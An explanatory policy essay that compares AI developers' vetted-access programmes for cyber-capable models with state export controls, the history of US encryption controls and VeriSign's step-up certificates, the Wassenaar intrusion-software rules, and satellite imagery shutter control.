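# How AI companies' control over access to dangerous models works as foreign policy

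## What an export control does, and how a company can do the same

Export controls are laws that require government permission to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreign persons or places. States use them to choose who can buy weapons and dual-use items, which have both civilian or defensive uses and military or harmful ones. In 2026 two American AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began making the same kind of choice about their own products. They offered some models only to users they had vetted, including governments, because those models were so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

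A national cyber agency that wants such a model has to ask the company for it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to a group of firms and organisations through Project Glasswing and withheld it from the public. CISA, the US agency that helps to protect banks and power plants from hackers, did not have access that month, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although some other federal agencies were using the model. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was discussing with Anthropic the terms on which agencies might join. CISA could at least hope that its own government would press an American company on its behalf, whereas an agency with the same job in Kenya or Indonesia would be asking a foreign company that has no obligation to reply. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls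 such countries "dependent states", which can use the most capable AI only as long as foreign companies choose to sell it to them and those companies' governments allow the sale.

### The parts of an export control

An export control begins with a list. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations. Its Commerce Control List gives each controlled item a classification number, technical specifications and licence requirements. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* gives the example of number 3A090, which covers AI chips above a set performance threshold, so an exporter can check a chip against the entry before selling it. Whether an item is listed depends on more than its danger. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which 48 governments coordinate their nuclear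 exports, also considers whether proliferators have sought the item, how many suppliers there are and how much ordinary industry uses it. US controls mostly don't cover software that its maker has already published without restriction.

An export control also has an authority that decides cases. BIS alone determines whether an item comes under the regulations and what licence it needs, and a company in doubt can ask for an advisory opinion. BIS can also impose a licence requirement without changing the list, by sending a company a private notice called an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public comment period that new rules normally need, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China before the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic in June 2026.

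The authority then considers the buyer and the purpose. The US Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence for goods that others in the same country can buy without one. Some purposes require a licence even when the item is on no control list. In 2003 the members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 states, agreed that each must have such "catch-all" controls for anything that may be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted a similar rule for nuclear explosives the next year.

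Permission often comes with conditions, and someone has to check that the buyer meets them. A government that imports reactor equipment from a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group promises to use it peacefully, protect it physically and not pass it on without the exporter's consent. If it has no nuclear weapons, it must also accept international inspection. Checks on less tangible exports usually rely on paperwork. One US exemption lets a foreign company share controlled technology with employees of other nationalities if, among other things, it screens them for ties to certain restricted countries, keeps the records for at least five years and shows them to the Bureau of Industry and Security on request.

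BIS can punish violators with a denial order, which bars a person or firm from dealing in controlled American items, and serious violations are crimes. The appeals process is the weakest part of the American system. A firm can appeal a BIS decision to a senior official in the Commerce Department, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, exempts most such decisions from the usual rules for court review of US agencies. A comparison between a company's scheme and a state's should therefore not overstate the due process that the state provides.

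A company that makes something nobody else can supply can already do most of what an export control does. It can choose which product to restrict, ask applicants who they are and what they intend, write conditions into the contract and cut off customers who break them, but it cannot jail anyone. An applicant it turns down has no contract to sue under, so any appeal goes back to the company.

### Shipping a model and hosting it

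A company's control over a model depends on what it gives the customer. A trained AI model consists of weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and whoever holds the weights can run the model. A company that ships the weights, like a firm that sells a machine tool, can ask the buyer for promises, but the buyer can use the product without the company. With most commercial models, customers instead get hosted access, which means they send requests over the internet to a model whose weights stay on the company's servers. The company can then watch for misuse, set limits on each account and end the service at any time.

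Export law fits the first arrangement much better than the second. As Rozenshtein points out, weights are the technology itself and so the natural thing to control, but a control on them would not cover ordinary foreign users of a hosted model, who never receive the weights. It would cover some of the company's own staff, because of the rule on deemed exports. Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A laboratory in Boston that shows controlled designs to a Brazilian engineer has legally exported them to Brazil. Under the regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *15 CFR 734.13*, the home country is based on the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who left Iran and became French counts as French.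 US citizens and permanent residents are exempt.

It is much less clear whether hosted access is an export at all. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that BIS has issued advisory opinions since 2009 that treat cloud services as outside its authority. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote use of controlled technology under the law. The House text appears broad enough to cover hosted AI models, while the Senate text covers only rented computing infrastructure. Under the existing regulations, anyone who hands over login details knowing that they will release controlled software needs the same permission they would need to hand over the software itself. This rule would plainly cover a login that let a foreigner download restricted weights, but it seems not to cover one that only lets the user put questions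 to the model, because that releases no weights. A government could instead try to control the model's answers. Rozenshtein thinks a case could be made for this, since the regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working attack code might qualify.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, the difficulty arises because the law grew up around discrete transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, while a hosted model is a service that runs all the time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) similarly says that to restrict remote access to rented chips, officials have to manage use over time, where before they blocked shipments. Woodward and Rogoyski describe this as a shift from controlling things to controlling relationships.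 A company that hosts a model already manages those relationships as part of its business. A government that wants the same control has to work through the company, at least until it builds its own way to exercise it.

### The supplier regimes are not treaties

The main international export control regimes are political arrangements among supplier states, which put them into effect through their own laws. They aren't based on treaties, so a company's scheme doesn't fall short just because it lacks one.

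CoCom was the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on technology for the Soviet bloc. Its 17 members closed it on 31 March 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996, with more members and no declared target. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page lists 42 participating states, including Russia and the United States. They agree by consensus on common lists of arms and dual-use items, but the decision to allow or refuse a sale is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* explains that the lists have no legal force until a state writes them into national law. Israel has copied them into its own law without joining.

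The other regimes work in much the same way. The Missile Technology Control Regime describes itself as "not a treaty" and has no system for verifying compliance. The Nuclear Suppliers Group calls itself voluntary and does not decide licence applications collectively. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials, states on its *About us* page that it imposes no legally binding obligations.

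Some of these groups work alongside binding treaties. Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids parties from supplying nuclear material or specially designed equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless international safeguards apply (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). The article didn't specify which equipment counted. Suppliers began meeting in the early 1970s to settle that, and India's nuclear test in 1974 led the main exporters to form the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Australia Group similarly works alongside the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention, and all its participants belong to both. Missile exporters have no comparable treaty.

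A company lacks more than a treaty. Its decisions don't rest on a public law that a legislature could amend, and it can change its own list overnight. The regimes also give states a way to stop one supplier from selling what another has refused. A member of the missile regime, for example, must consult before it exports an item that a fellow member has denied. A company can't hold its competitors to a similar rule. It also has no officials who answer to the public. US regulations, by contrast, specify which two officeholders can authorise even an "is informed" notice about foreign-made goods, and require a signed written version within two working days if the first notice was oral.

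### Hubs, and who controls them

A refusal to sell matters only if the buyer can't get the product elsewhere. *Weaponised interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), gives the standard account of how buyers end up in that position. They argue that traffic in global networks for money and data comes to run through a few hubs, because a service becomes more useful as more people use it and newcomers join where everyone else already is. One of their two main cases is SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment instructions. It served about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. The banks that built it wanted faster and safer messages and had no thought of sanctions.

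A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The state also needs domestic laws and agencies that let it use that authority. The United States, with its European allies, had both the authority and the institutions for SWIFT, so it could watch and exclude. In their account, it also had jurisdiction over the internet's hubs but had no institutions for demanding that other countries be disconnected, so it could only watch.

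In this theory, firms build the hubs and states weaponise them. Farrell and Newman's history also shows that a hub's private owner, or a firm that might become one, can alarm others without a state being involved. SWIFT exists partly because First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, was developing its own messaging system in the 1970s, and rival banks feared depending on it. Once SWIFT dominated the market, it refused to admit La Poste, the French postal company, saying it was not a traditional bank. The European Commission found in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and had to open access to its network. So firms that were excluded from a hub, or feared depending on one, have sometimes been able to build a rival or find a regulator with power over the hub.

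Farrell and Newman's two conditions don't apply when the hub is an AI developer and the developer makes the decision. A firm needs neither jurisdiction nor a statute to turn a customer down. If it hosts the model, it also has the panopticon. But its position is less secure than SWIFT's. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that the hub here is a handful of products and the cloud systems that serve them, not a network. A bank uses SWIFT because other banks do, whereas a cyber agency loses little by choosing a different model from its neighbours'. Farrell and Newman exclude from their theory goods that many suppliers sell and that need no network, so a developer's chokepoint probably lasts only as long as its lead over other suppliers.

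The government with jurisdiction over an AI company can also overrule it, as the US government did to Anthropic in June 2026. A foreign customer of hosted AI therefore depends on both the company and that government. The government has two kinds of power over the customer, according to a July 2026 analysis in Lawfare. It can cut off access (a "kill switch"), and it can compel an American provider to produce data the provider holds abroad (a "long arm").

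### When a refusal to sell is foreign policy

A company's refusal to serve a customer becomes foreign policy in effect when it discriminates between states, on security grounds, over something that states need. SWIFT's refusal of La Poste does not qualify, because although economies depend on the service, the reason had nothing to do with security. A firm that stays out of a small country because the market would not cover its costs also lacks a security reason. A firm that withholds a dangerous model from every customer in the world has a security reason but does not discriminate between states. CISA's lack of access in April 2026 does not count either, because CISA is an agency of the company's own country.

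A company can discriminate between countries without mentioning nationality, by choosing criteria that admit some countries' institutions and exclude those of others. Only the resulting pattern of access matters, whatever the company intended. If the home government ordered the refusal, the company is carrying out the government's policy rather than its own.

Legally, foreign policy belongs to states, and a company that picks its customers is doing business, however grave the consequences. So the company makes foreign policy only "in effect". But a government that is denied access loses the same thing whether a state or a company denies it, and it has fewer ways to hold a company to account. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, wrote after the June order that the US administration had to say who decides when a threat is serious enough, on what quality of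 evidence, and through what process. A government refused by a company would want the same answers, but a company has no legislature or embassy through which to demand them.

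## Encryption controls and why most of them ended

In the 1990s the US government tried to decide which foreigners could use strong encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. From 1997 a private company, VeriSign, granted some of the permissions by issuing certificates, which lost their purpose in less than three years. These certificates are the nearest precedent for the AI companies' access programmes of 2026, such as Project Glasswing.

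The government mainly worried about losing its ability to eavesdrop. In a statement quoted in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999), a State Department official warned that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide information from the United States.

### A munition measured in bits

Until the end of 1996, most encryption products were on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, and exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Whether they got one depended largely on the length of the encryption key.

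An encryption key is a number, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible keys. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message can try to read it by testing every possible key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that tested roughly 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, testing all 1.1 trillion or so 40-bit keys takes about 12 seconds, and testing every 56-bit key takes about nine days. Testing every 128-bit key would take about 10<sup>20</sup> years, and even a machine a million times faster would need 10<sup>14</sup> years.

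American companies therefore made two editions of their browsers, one with 128-bit encryption for customers at home and an export edition limited to 40 bits. A connection was only as strong as its weaker end. According to *README.GlobalID*, the documentation for the web-server software mod_ssl, a European with an export browser got a 40-bit connection even from a server that supported 128-bit encryption.

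In November 1996 President Clinton ordered non-military encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, the forerunner of BIS, wrote the new rules. Companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a single review, which might take only seven days. The bureau's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) let manufacturers export 56-bit products until the end of 1998 if they committed to "key recovery" and showed every six months that they were keeping to their plans.

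A key-recovery product lets officials with legal authority read what a user has encrypted, without the user's cooperation or knowledge. The bureau's technical criteria required that the product not work until such access was possible. Its output also had to identify, at least once every three hours, whoever held the keys.

Other exporters could use an exemption for published software or argue that foreign firms already sold the same thing. The bureau allowed neither for encryption software. Posting it online counted as an export unless the site took precautions, such as checking that every computer requesting a copy was in the United States or Canada. Clinton had determined that exports might do harm even if foreign firms sold equivalent products, and that the facts were too sensitive for a court to review.

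### Strong encryption for approved banks

Online banking needed stronger encryption than 40 bits, and the government was willing to make an exception for it. In June 1997 Netscape (1997) announced that the Commerce Department would let it export a browser with 128-bit encryption, as well as server software for "certified banks worldwide". A certificate from VeriSign, a small file vouching for a website's identity, would switch the encryption on. VeriSign received its own licence in July, after the National Security Agency and the FBI had been consulted, according to a news agency report forwarded by Farber (1997), *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs*. The banks did not have to deposit copies of their keys with anyone, because officials reasoned that banks already gave investigators transaction records on lawful request.

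Weinstein (1997), a Netscape engineer, called the files "magic banking certs" and noted that the permission had no effect until organisations began to get approval. By September, Microsoft (1997), which had a licence for the same kind of scheme, said more than 20 banks would use it, including banks in Ecuador, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) turned this case-by-case practice into a general rule. A foreign bank qualified if a banking regulator in its own country supervised it, so the United States relied on other governments to decide what counted as a bank. The bank also had to be in one of 44 listed countries or be a branch of a bank in one. Officials had picked countries that belonged to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, or had effective laws against it. The list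 did not follow alliances very closely. It included Kenya, Brazil and Ecuador but not India, Indonesia or South Korea, which is a US treaty ally.

A bank in an unlisted country could still get the software if the exporter obtained a licence. The bureau promised to look favourably on such applications unless it had concerns about the country or the customer. Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria were excluded altogether. Approved banks could use the software to encrypt their own business communications and their dealings with customers, but not to carry messages between customers.

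The bureau reviewed each product once, and VeriSign dealt with the applicants. According to VeriSign's *Securing Your Web Site For Business* (1999), the company checked documents such as articles of incorporation to confirm an organisation's identity before issuing any certificate. To get the special certificate, called a Global Server ID, an organisation outside the United States also had to belong to an eligible category.

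The customer's browser made the final check at the moment of connection. Netscape's patent for the method, by Weinstein, Weinstein and Elgamal, in *SSL step-up*, describes how:

1. The browser contacts the bank's server and offers only weak encryption. It has to make this offer before it can see whose server it is.
2. The server sends its certificate, and the two computers set up a weak connection.
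3. The browser looks for a special marker in the certificate and traces the certificate back to its issuer. It then compares the issuer with a list built into the browser. Users were not meant to be able to change that list, because it could contain only issuers that the government had approved.
4. If the certificate passes, the browser negotiates again and offers strong encryption, which then protects the customer's data. If it fails, the data travels over the weak connection.

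The customer did not have to do anything. A log in mod_ssl's documentation shows a connection starting at 40 bits and moving to 128.

This gave VeriSign a strong position, because a competitor's certificates would not work unless browser makers built that competitor into their lists. Cook (1999), who worked for a rival firm, C2Net, reported that VeriSign charged $895 a year for a Global Server ID and $349 for a regular certificate. C2Net made its Stronghold web server outside the United States and could sell it worldwide without American permission. It applied for a US licence anyway, because otherwise VeriSign could not issue the special certificates to sites running Stronghold. Control of the certificates therefore gave the US government influence over foreign-made software too. The certificates expired every year, so Cook warned that companies relying on them were vulnerable to future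 rule changes.

In March 1999 the Commerce Department widened the exception, letting VeriSign sell to online merchants, health-care and insurance organisations and the overseas subsidiaries of US companies, as American Banker's *Verisign gets go ahead on ID certificate sales* reported. Foreign merchants that sold items on the US Munitions List remained ineligible for the new exemption, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*.

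VeriSign presented its certificates as a way to avoid both key escrow and government approval, according to InternetNews' *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates*. This was nearly true for customers, because the US government had already approved whole categories of users. But the government, not VeriSign, defined those categories in a published rule. If a bank fell outside them, its own government knew which American department to complain to. In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic both set the criteria for access to Mythos and applied them.

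### Why the controls gave way

Strong encryption was hard to keep in one country because anyone who had the code could copy it. The export versions of browsers contained the 128-bit code, but it was disabled. A program called Fortify switched it on, and mod_ssl's documentation explained how to make a certificate and edit the browser's files so that the browser would treat it as one that unlocked strong encryption.

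The export rules exempted printed books of encryption source code, the human-readable text of a program, but required a licence for the same text on a disk. In 1997 supporters of PGP, Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program, took its source code out of the United States as printed books. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. The government had earlier investigated Zimmermann for about three years over PGP's appearance on the internet, and had dropped the case without charges.

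Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption software, because the mathematics was public and a small team could turn it into a product. A George Washington University survey in 1999 counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Clinton's order had made foreign availability legally irrelevant, but foreign buyers could still choose these products.

A 1996 National Research Council report estimated that the controls cost American companies at least a few hundred million dollars a year in lost sales. Exporters also complained to the bureau about slow decisions and having to file a new application to add one country to a licence. Customers abroad wanted the American products. An executive at Bankers Trust Australia said that the bank exception had removed "the most critical obstacle" to offering secure services online.

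The United States needed other supplier countries to apply the same controls, and they did so only in part. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a general exemption for mass-market encryption software with a narrower one, the Cryptography Note, and lifted controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits (Federal Register 2000). This formally tightened control of strong mass-market products in countries that had not restricted them. But the members did not adopt the preference for key recovery that the United States had sought, and two years later they removed the 64-bit limit.

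The controls were also challenged in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein had written a short encryption program called Snuffle. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, the department told him that the program was a munition and needed a licence. It said his paper describing the method needed one too, but withdrew that claim after he sued. He argued that the rules violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and a district court agreed.

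In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that result by two votes to one. Fletcher's majority opinion held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring permission before publishing it was a prior restraint on speech. Such a restraint needs strict safeguards, and the export rules had few. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export might be inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests, a case could wait indefinitely once it reached the President, and no court could review the final decision. The ruling was narrow because it took no position on object code, the machine-readable form that ordinary users run.

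In September, Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the May opinion and ordered the rehearing by a larger panel that the government had requested. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place, and the case went back to the district court, which dismissed it in 2003. *Bernstein* is therefore a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, although another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. EFF still invokes the encryption cases, now against controls on AI models.

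The new rules, issued in January 2000, let companies export encryption of any key length to most non-government users after a technical review. Retail products could also go to foreign governments, and people could post freely available source code online if they notified the bureau. The University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography* explains that up-to-date browsers no longer needed the special certificates. How much the lawsuit contributed is unclear. It gave the government a reason to settle the matter before a court did, but the policy was already failing because the people the government most wanted to keep from strong encryption could download it.

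Some controls remain. Encryption has its own part of the Commerce Control List, and exporters must submit certain products to BIS for review or file reports on them. They need a licence to sell some stronger network equipment to foreign governments and, in many cases, to export tools for breaking encryption. Exports to embargoed countries are still prohibited, and encryption designed for military use is still on the Munitions List.

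### The 2013 control on hacking tools

In December 2013, the Wassenaar members agreed to control tools for "intrusion software", which is closer than encryption to the capability that now worries AI companies. European firms had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists. The members defined intrusion software as code that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also either takes or alters data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The new controls covered systems for creating, delivering or operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

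The European Union adopted the entries at the end of 2014. BIS published its own proposal in May 2015, and security researchers objected strongly. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a working exploit can easily fit the definition. Explaining how it works to the foreign company that has to fix the flaw might then be an export of controlled technology. Under the rule on deemed exports, explaining it to a colleague of another nationality in the same office might be one too. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. BIS had planned to look favourably on sales to government users in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, but that would not have helped a researcher who urgently needed to report a bug to a firm in Brazil.

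BIS received more than 260 comments and did not put the proposal into force. Instead, the United States went back to the other members, and in 2017 they exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. BIS introduced its own version in 2022, which has a broad exemption but still restricts sales to government users in countries such as China and Russia.

The drafters tried to define dangerous items by what they do, but found that defenders use items that do the same things. The later amendments took into account the purpose of an exchange and the identity of the recipient. An access programme for a model like Mythos starts from those criteria, which is a point in its favour. It can still fail as the 2015 proposal did, by leaving out people who defend systems but are not on anyone's list of trusted organisations.

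### How far the comparison with AI holds

The encryption controls don't show that restrictions on hosted models will fail, though they are often taken as proof that restrictions on software do. The customer of a hosted model never receives a copy, whereas a bank's customer in 1998 already had the strong code on the computer and needed only a patch to use it. A Global Server ID also lasted until the end of its year, while access to a hosted model, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, can disappear in days, without notice and regardless of alliances.

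A company that hosts a model can also see what its customers do with it. VeriSign knew which banks held its certificates, but it could not read communications between the banks and their customers. The US government spent years trying to gain access to encrypted communications through key recovery, which few users wanted and other states declined to promote. A company that hosts a model can have similar access without asking for it, so it does not have to rely mostly on advance checks the way the encryption rules did. A foreign government that uses the model to examine its own networks may be uncomfortable with this, since its requests could reveal where those networks are weak.

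The two technologies also do different kinds of harm. Encryption mainly protects its user, and the United States risked losing intelligence as it spread. A model that finds and exploits flaws can be used directly to break into someone else's systems. The case for restricting it is therefore stronger than it was for encryption, and the intrusion-software dispute is the better guide to how such a restriction harms defenders. Refusing a legitimate user does similar harm in all these cases, though. A bank without strong encryption left its customers' data readable by others, and a cyber agency without a capable model may find flaws in its systems later than an attacker does.

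Of the reasons encryption controls ended, foreign supply is the most likely to recur with AI, though more slowly. A few programmers could write a strong encryption product from published mathematics, but training a leading AI model takes enormous computing power. The developer's control therefore lasts longer, at least until someone releases the weights of a comparable model for anyone to copy.

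## Satellite imagery and navigation: who could be refused, and by whom

The United States also had an early lead in satellite imagery, but in the 1970s other governments complained that it shared too much. In July 1972 it launched the first Earth Resources Technology Satellite, later renamed Landsat, and sold the pictures cheaply to anyone. Several states objected that nobody should study their territory from space, or pass on the results, without asking them first. The main dispute later became who could buy images and who could stop the sale.

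### Prior consent or open skies

At the United Nations, Brazil and Argentina proposed a treaty that would have banned satellite surveys of a country's natural resources without its consent. France and the Soviet Union proposed a milder text, *Draft Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1974), which left states free to collect images. But a state that learned about another's natural resources this way could not publish the information, or give it to any other government, organisation or person, without the other state's consent. The only exception was for natural disasters and threats to the environment.

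Stowe, a State Department official, described the fears behind these proposals in *Diplomatic and Legal Aspects of Remote Sensing* (1976). Rich states and private companies could interpret the images better than the countries photographed, and might enter negotiations knowing more about a country's resources than its own government did. Some states worried more that their neighbours could locate their airfields or learn how their harvests were going.

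The United States replied that a country's right to control its minerals did not extend to all information about them. It also argued that a consent rule would make access less equal, because American law would probably give American citizens the data anyway, while some foreigners would get parts of it and others none. This was a good argument against the Franco-Soviet text in particular, because a state with its own satellites would still have had the pictures. It also suited the United States, which Stowe conceded had "much to gain and little to lose" from openness.

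The American side mostly won. On 3 December 1986 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, the *Principles relating to Remote Sensing of the Earth from Outer Space*, which do not require the consent of the state being observed. Principle XII promises this "sensed state" access to the data as soon as they exist, "on a non-discriminatory basis and on reasonable cost terms", along with any available analysis that participating states hold. Principle XIV makes states responsible for the conduct of their private operators.

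The UN General Assembly's principles on satellite observation promise a government access to images of its own territory, but a government that cannot get those images cannot enforce the promise. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, so the principles bind a state only if it writes them into its own law or they become customary law. The principles also cover only observation meant to improve the management of natural resources, land use or environmental protection, which leaves out military imagery. A government that wants pictures of troops gathering across its border has no claim under them, because the promise covers only its own land.

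### Licences with a shutter

The United States wrote part of the promise into law. Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, the Commerce Department licenses private imaging satellites through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The current regulations, in eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), require every licensed company to give any government that asks access to data on its own territory, without delay and on reasonable terms, unless the law or the company's licence forbids it. Kenya's government can therefore cite an American rule when it asks an American company for images of Kenya, but it has no such rule to cite when it asks for an AI model.

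No private company was operating an imaging satellite when Congress passed the Act. By 1994 several had applied for licences, and officials told President Clinton that the market might be worth $5 billion to $15 billion by the end of the decade and that the American lead was shrinking. His directive, *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (White House, 1994), favoured licences for systems no better than those already on the world market or on their way to it, citing France's SPOT satellites as an example.

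In return, companies had to keep a year's record of what their satellites had photographed on request, let the government see it, and notify the government before signing major deals with new foreign customers. The best-known condition, shutter control, let the Secretary of Commerce order a company to limit what it collected or sold. The Secretary could do so only after the Secretary of Defense judged that there was a risk to national security, or the Secretary of State judged that there was a risk to foreign policy or international obligations. If the secretaries disagreed, they could appeal to the president.

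The directive also let American firms sell whole satellites abroad, but if a satellite had real military value, the United States had to be able to use its data and deny them to an adversary in a crisis. Officials restricted sales of the most sensitive components because they did not want "to assist foreign nations or entities to attain autonomous capabilities". The White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003) replaced the directive, but shutter control remained in the licensing rules.

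Shutter control is probably safer in court than the encryption rules that Bernstein challenged. The *Columbia Journalism Review*'s *Blind Spots* (2026) points out that a shutter-control order goes to a satellite company, not a newspaper, which largely protects the order from a First Amendment challenge. No court has had to decide the point, because the government has never formally issued such an order.

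### Limits that follow the market

The US Congress gave one country, Israel, special protection in a 1996 law called the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment. American companies can sell images of Israel only if they are no more detailed than those available from commercial sources, which in practice means foreign ones. Matt Korda, an imagery analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, told NPR (2023) that the restriction doesn't apply even to images of the United States.

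For more than two decades the limit was 2 metres, so each pixel had to cover at least 2 metres of ground, and a car parked in Tel Aviv was about two pixels long. Brothers (2020), briefing NOAA's advisory committee, dated the 2-metre limit to 1998. It also applied to researchers with no military purpose. Fradley (2020), in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant*, described campaigning against it with a colleague because it hampered their project to record endangered archaeological sites.

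In July 2020 the Department of Commerce (2020) lowered the limit to 0.4 metres, at which the same car is about 11 pixels long. It had checked sample images and found that several foreign sellers readily offered that level of detail. Few foreign companies were producing anything sharper, so the department went no lower. Under this test a restriction should end once it no longer keeps images from buyers, but officials have to check whether it does. They were slow to do so, and foreign companies were selling sharper pictures of Israel than the old limit allowed well before the department changed it.

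The same year, NOAA applied this reasoning to all its licences. In 2006 it had counted 25 American licences and about 29 foreign systems. By 2020 more than 250 further foreign systems were operating or planned, and over 40 other countries had Earth-observation satellites. NOAA conceded in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) that strict American rules had arguably driven some operators abroad and might have encouraged foreign competition. For example, American radar-imaging companies could not sell images with a resolution finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign rivals offered 0.24 metres.

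NOAA had first proposed to sort satellites by how much they might endanger national security. After companies objected that this would put almost all of them in the high-risk group, it sorted them by who else sold the same thing:

- **Tier 1** covers satellites whose data a buyer can already get from a source without an American licence, such as a foreign company. They are exempt from shutter control, because an order would not keep the data off the market.
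- **Tier 2** covers satellites whose only competitors also have American licences. Their operators must obey shutter-control orders.
- **Tier 3** covers satellites with no competitor anywhere. Their operators must obey orders too, and the Defense or State Department can add temporary conditions, normally for no more than three years.

A satellite moves to a lower tier when foreign competitors offer images similar enough for a buyer to accept in place of the satellite's own. A foreign government's spy satellite doesn't count as competition if nobody can buy its images.

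Under the 2020 rule, a restriction counts as useful only while the restricting country controls every supplier. This is nearly the opposite of Clinton's encryption order, under which foreign availability made no difference. A company that withholds an AI model could apply the 2020 rule's test by asking whether the people it refuses can get a comparable model elsewhere. But the test doesn't account for how much harm a product does, so a dangerous product with two suppliers in different countries would go almost unregulated.

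### How the government got its way without an order

When the United States began bombing Afghanistan in October 2001, Ikonos was the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. It belonged to an American company, Space Imaging. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to the pictures for about $1.9 million a month instead of invoking shutter control. The deal lasted about two months, during which news organisations and aid agencies could not buy recent close-up pictures of the war. They had no government order to challenge in court.

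Ukraine's loss of access in March 2025 was also the decision of a customer, the US government. After President Trump paused military aid and intelligence sharing, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies the government with maps and imagery analysis, suspended Ukraine from its Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery portal. The portal gives more than 55 partner nations access to commercial images that the US government has bought. According to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025), Ukraine could still buy images directly from the companies. Maxar, the American company that hosts the portal, said that customers decide how to share their data and that its other contracts had not changed.

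*Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) reported that Ukraine regained access on 12 March, a day after talks with the United States. Because Washington had stopped sharing much else at the same time, nobody can say how much the images affected the talks. CJR reports that Vantor (formerly Maxar) and similar companies then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own "sovereign" satellites and data.

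The restrictions of 2026 began with Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than 200 satellites. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February, news outlets used Planet's images to show damage to American bases and to a bombed Iranian school. On 6 March Planet began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf region by four days. On 11 March it lengthened the delay to 14 days and added Iran. Planet said it made both decisions itself, after talking to experts inside and outside government, to stop adversaries from using the images to target allied personnel and civilians.

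On 4 April Planet stopped releasing new images of the region indefinitely, and withheld pictures going back to about 9 March. This time it told customers by email that the US government had asked all satellite imagery providers to do so, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. Planet called its compliance voluntary and offered to release some images case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. The Pentagon would not say whether it had made the request, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. Vantor was also restricting access, but said it was following its own long-standing policies and told Reuters that the government had not contacted it, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Planet's email was therefore the only public evidence that month of a request to the whole industry.

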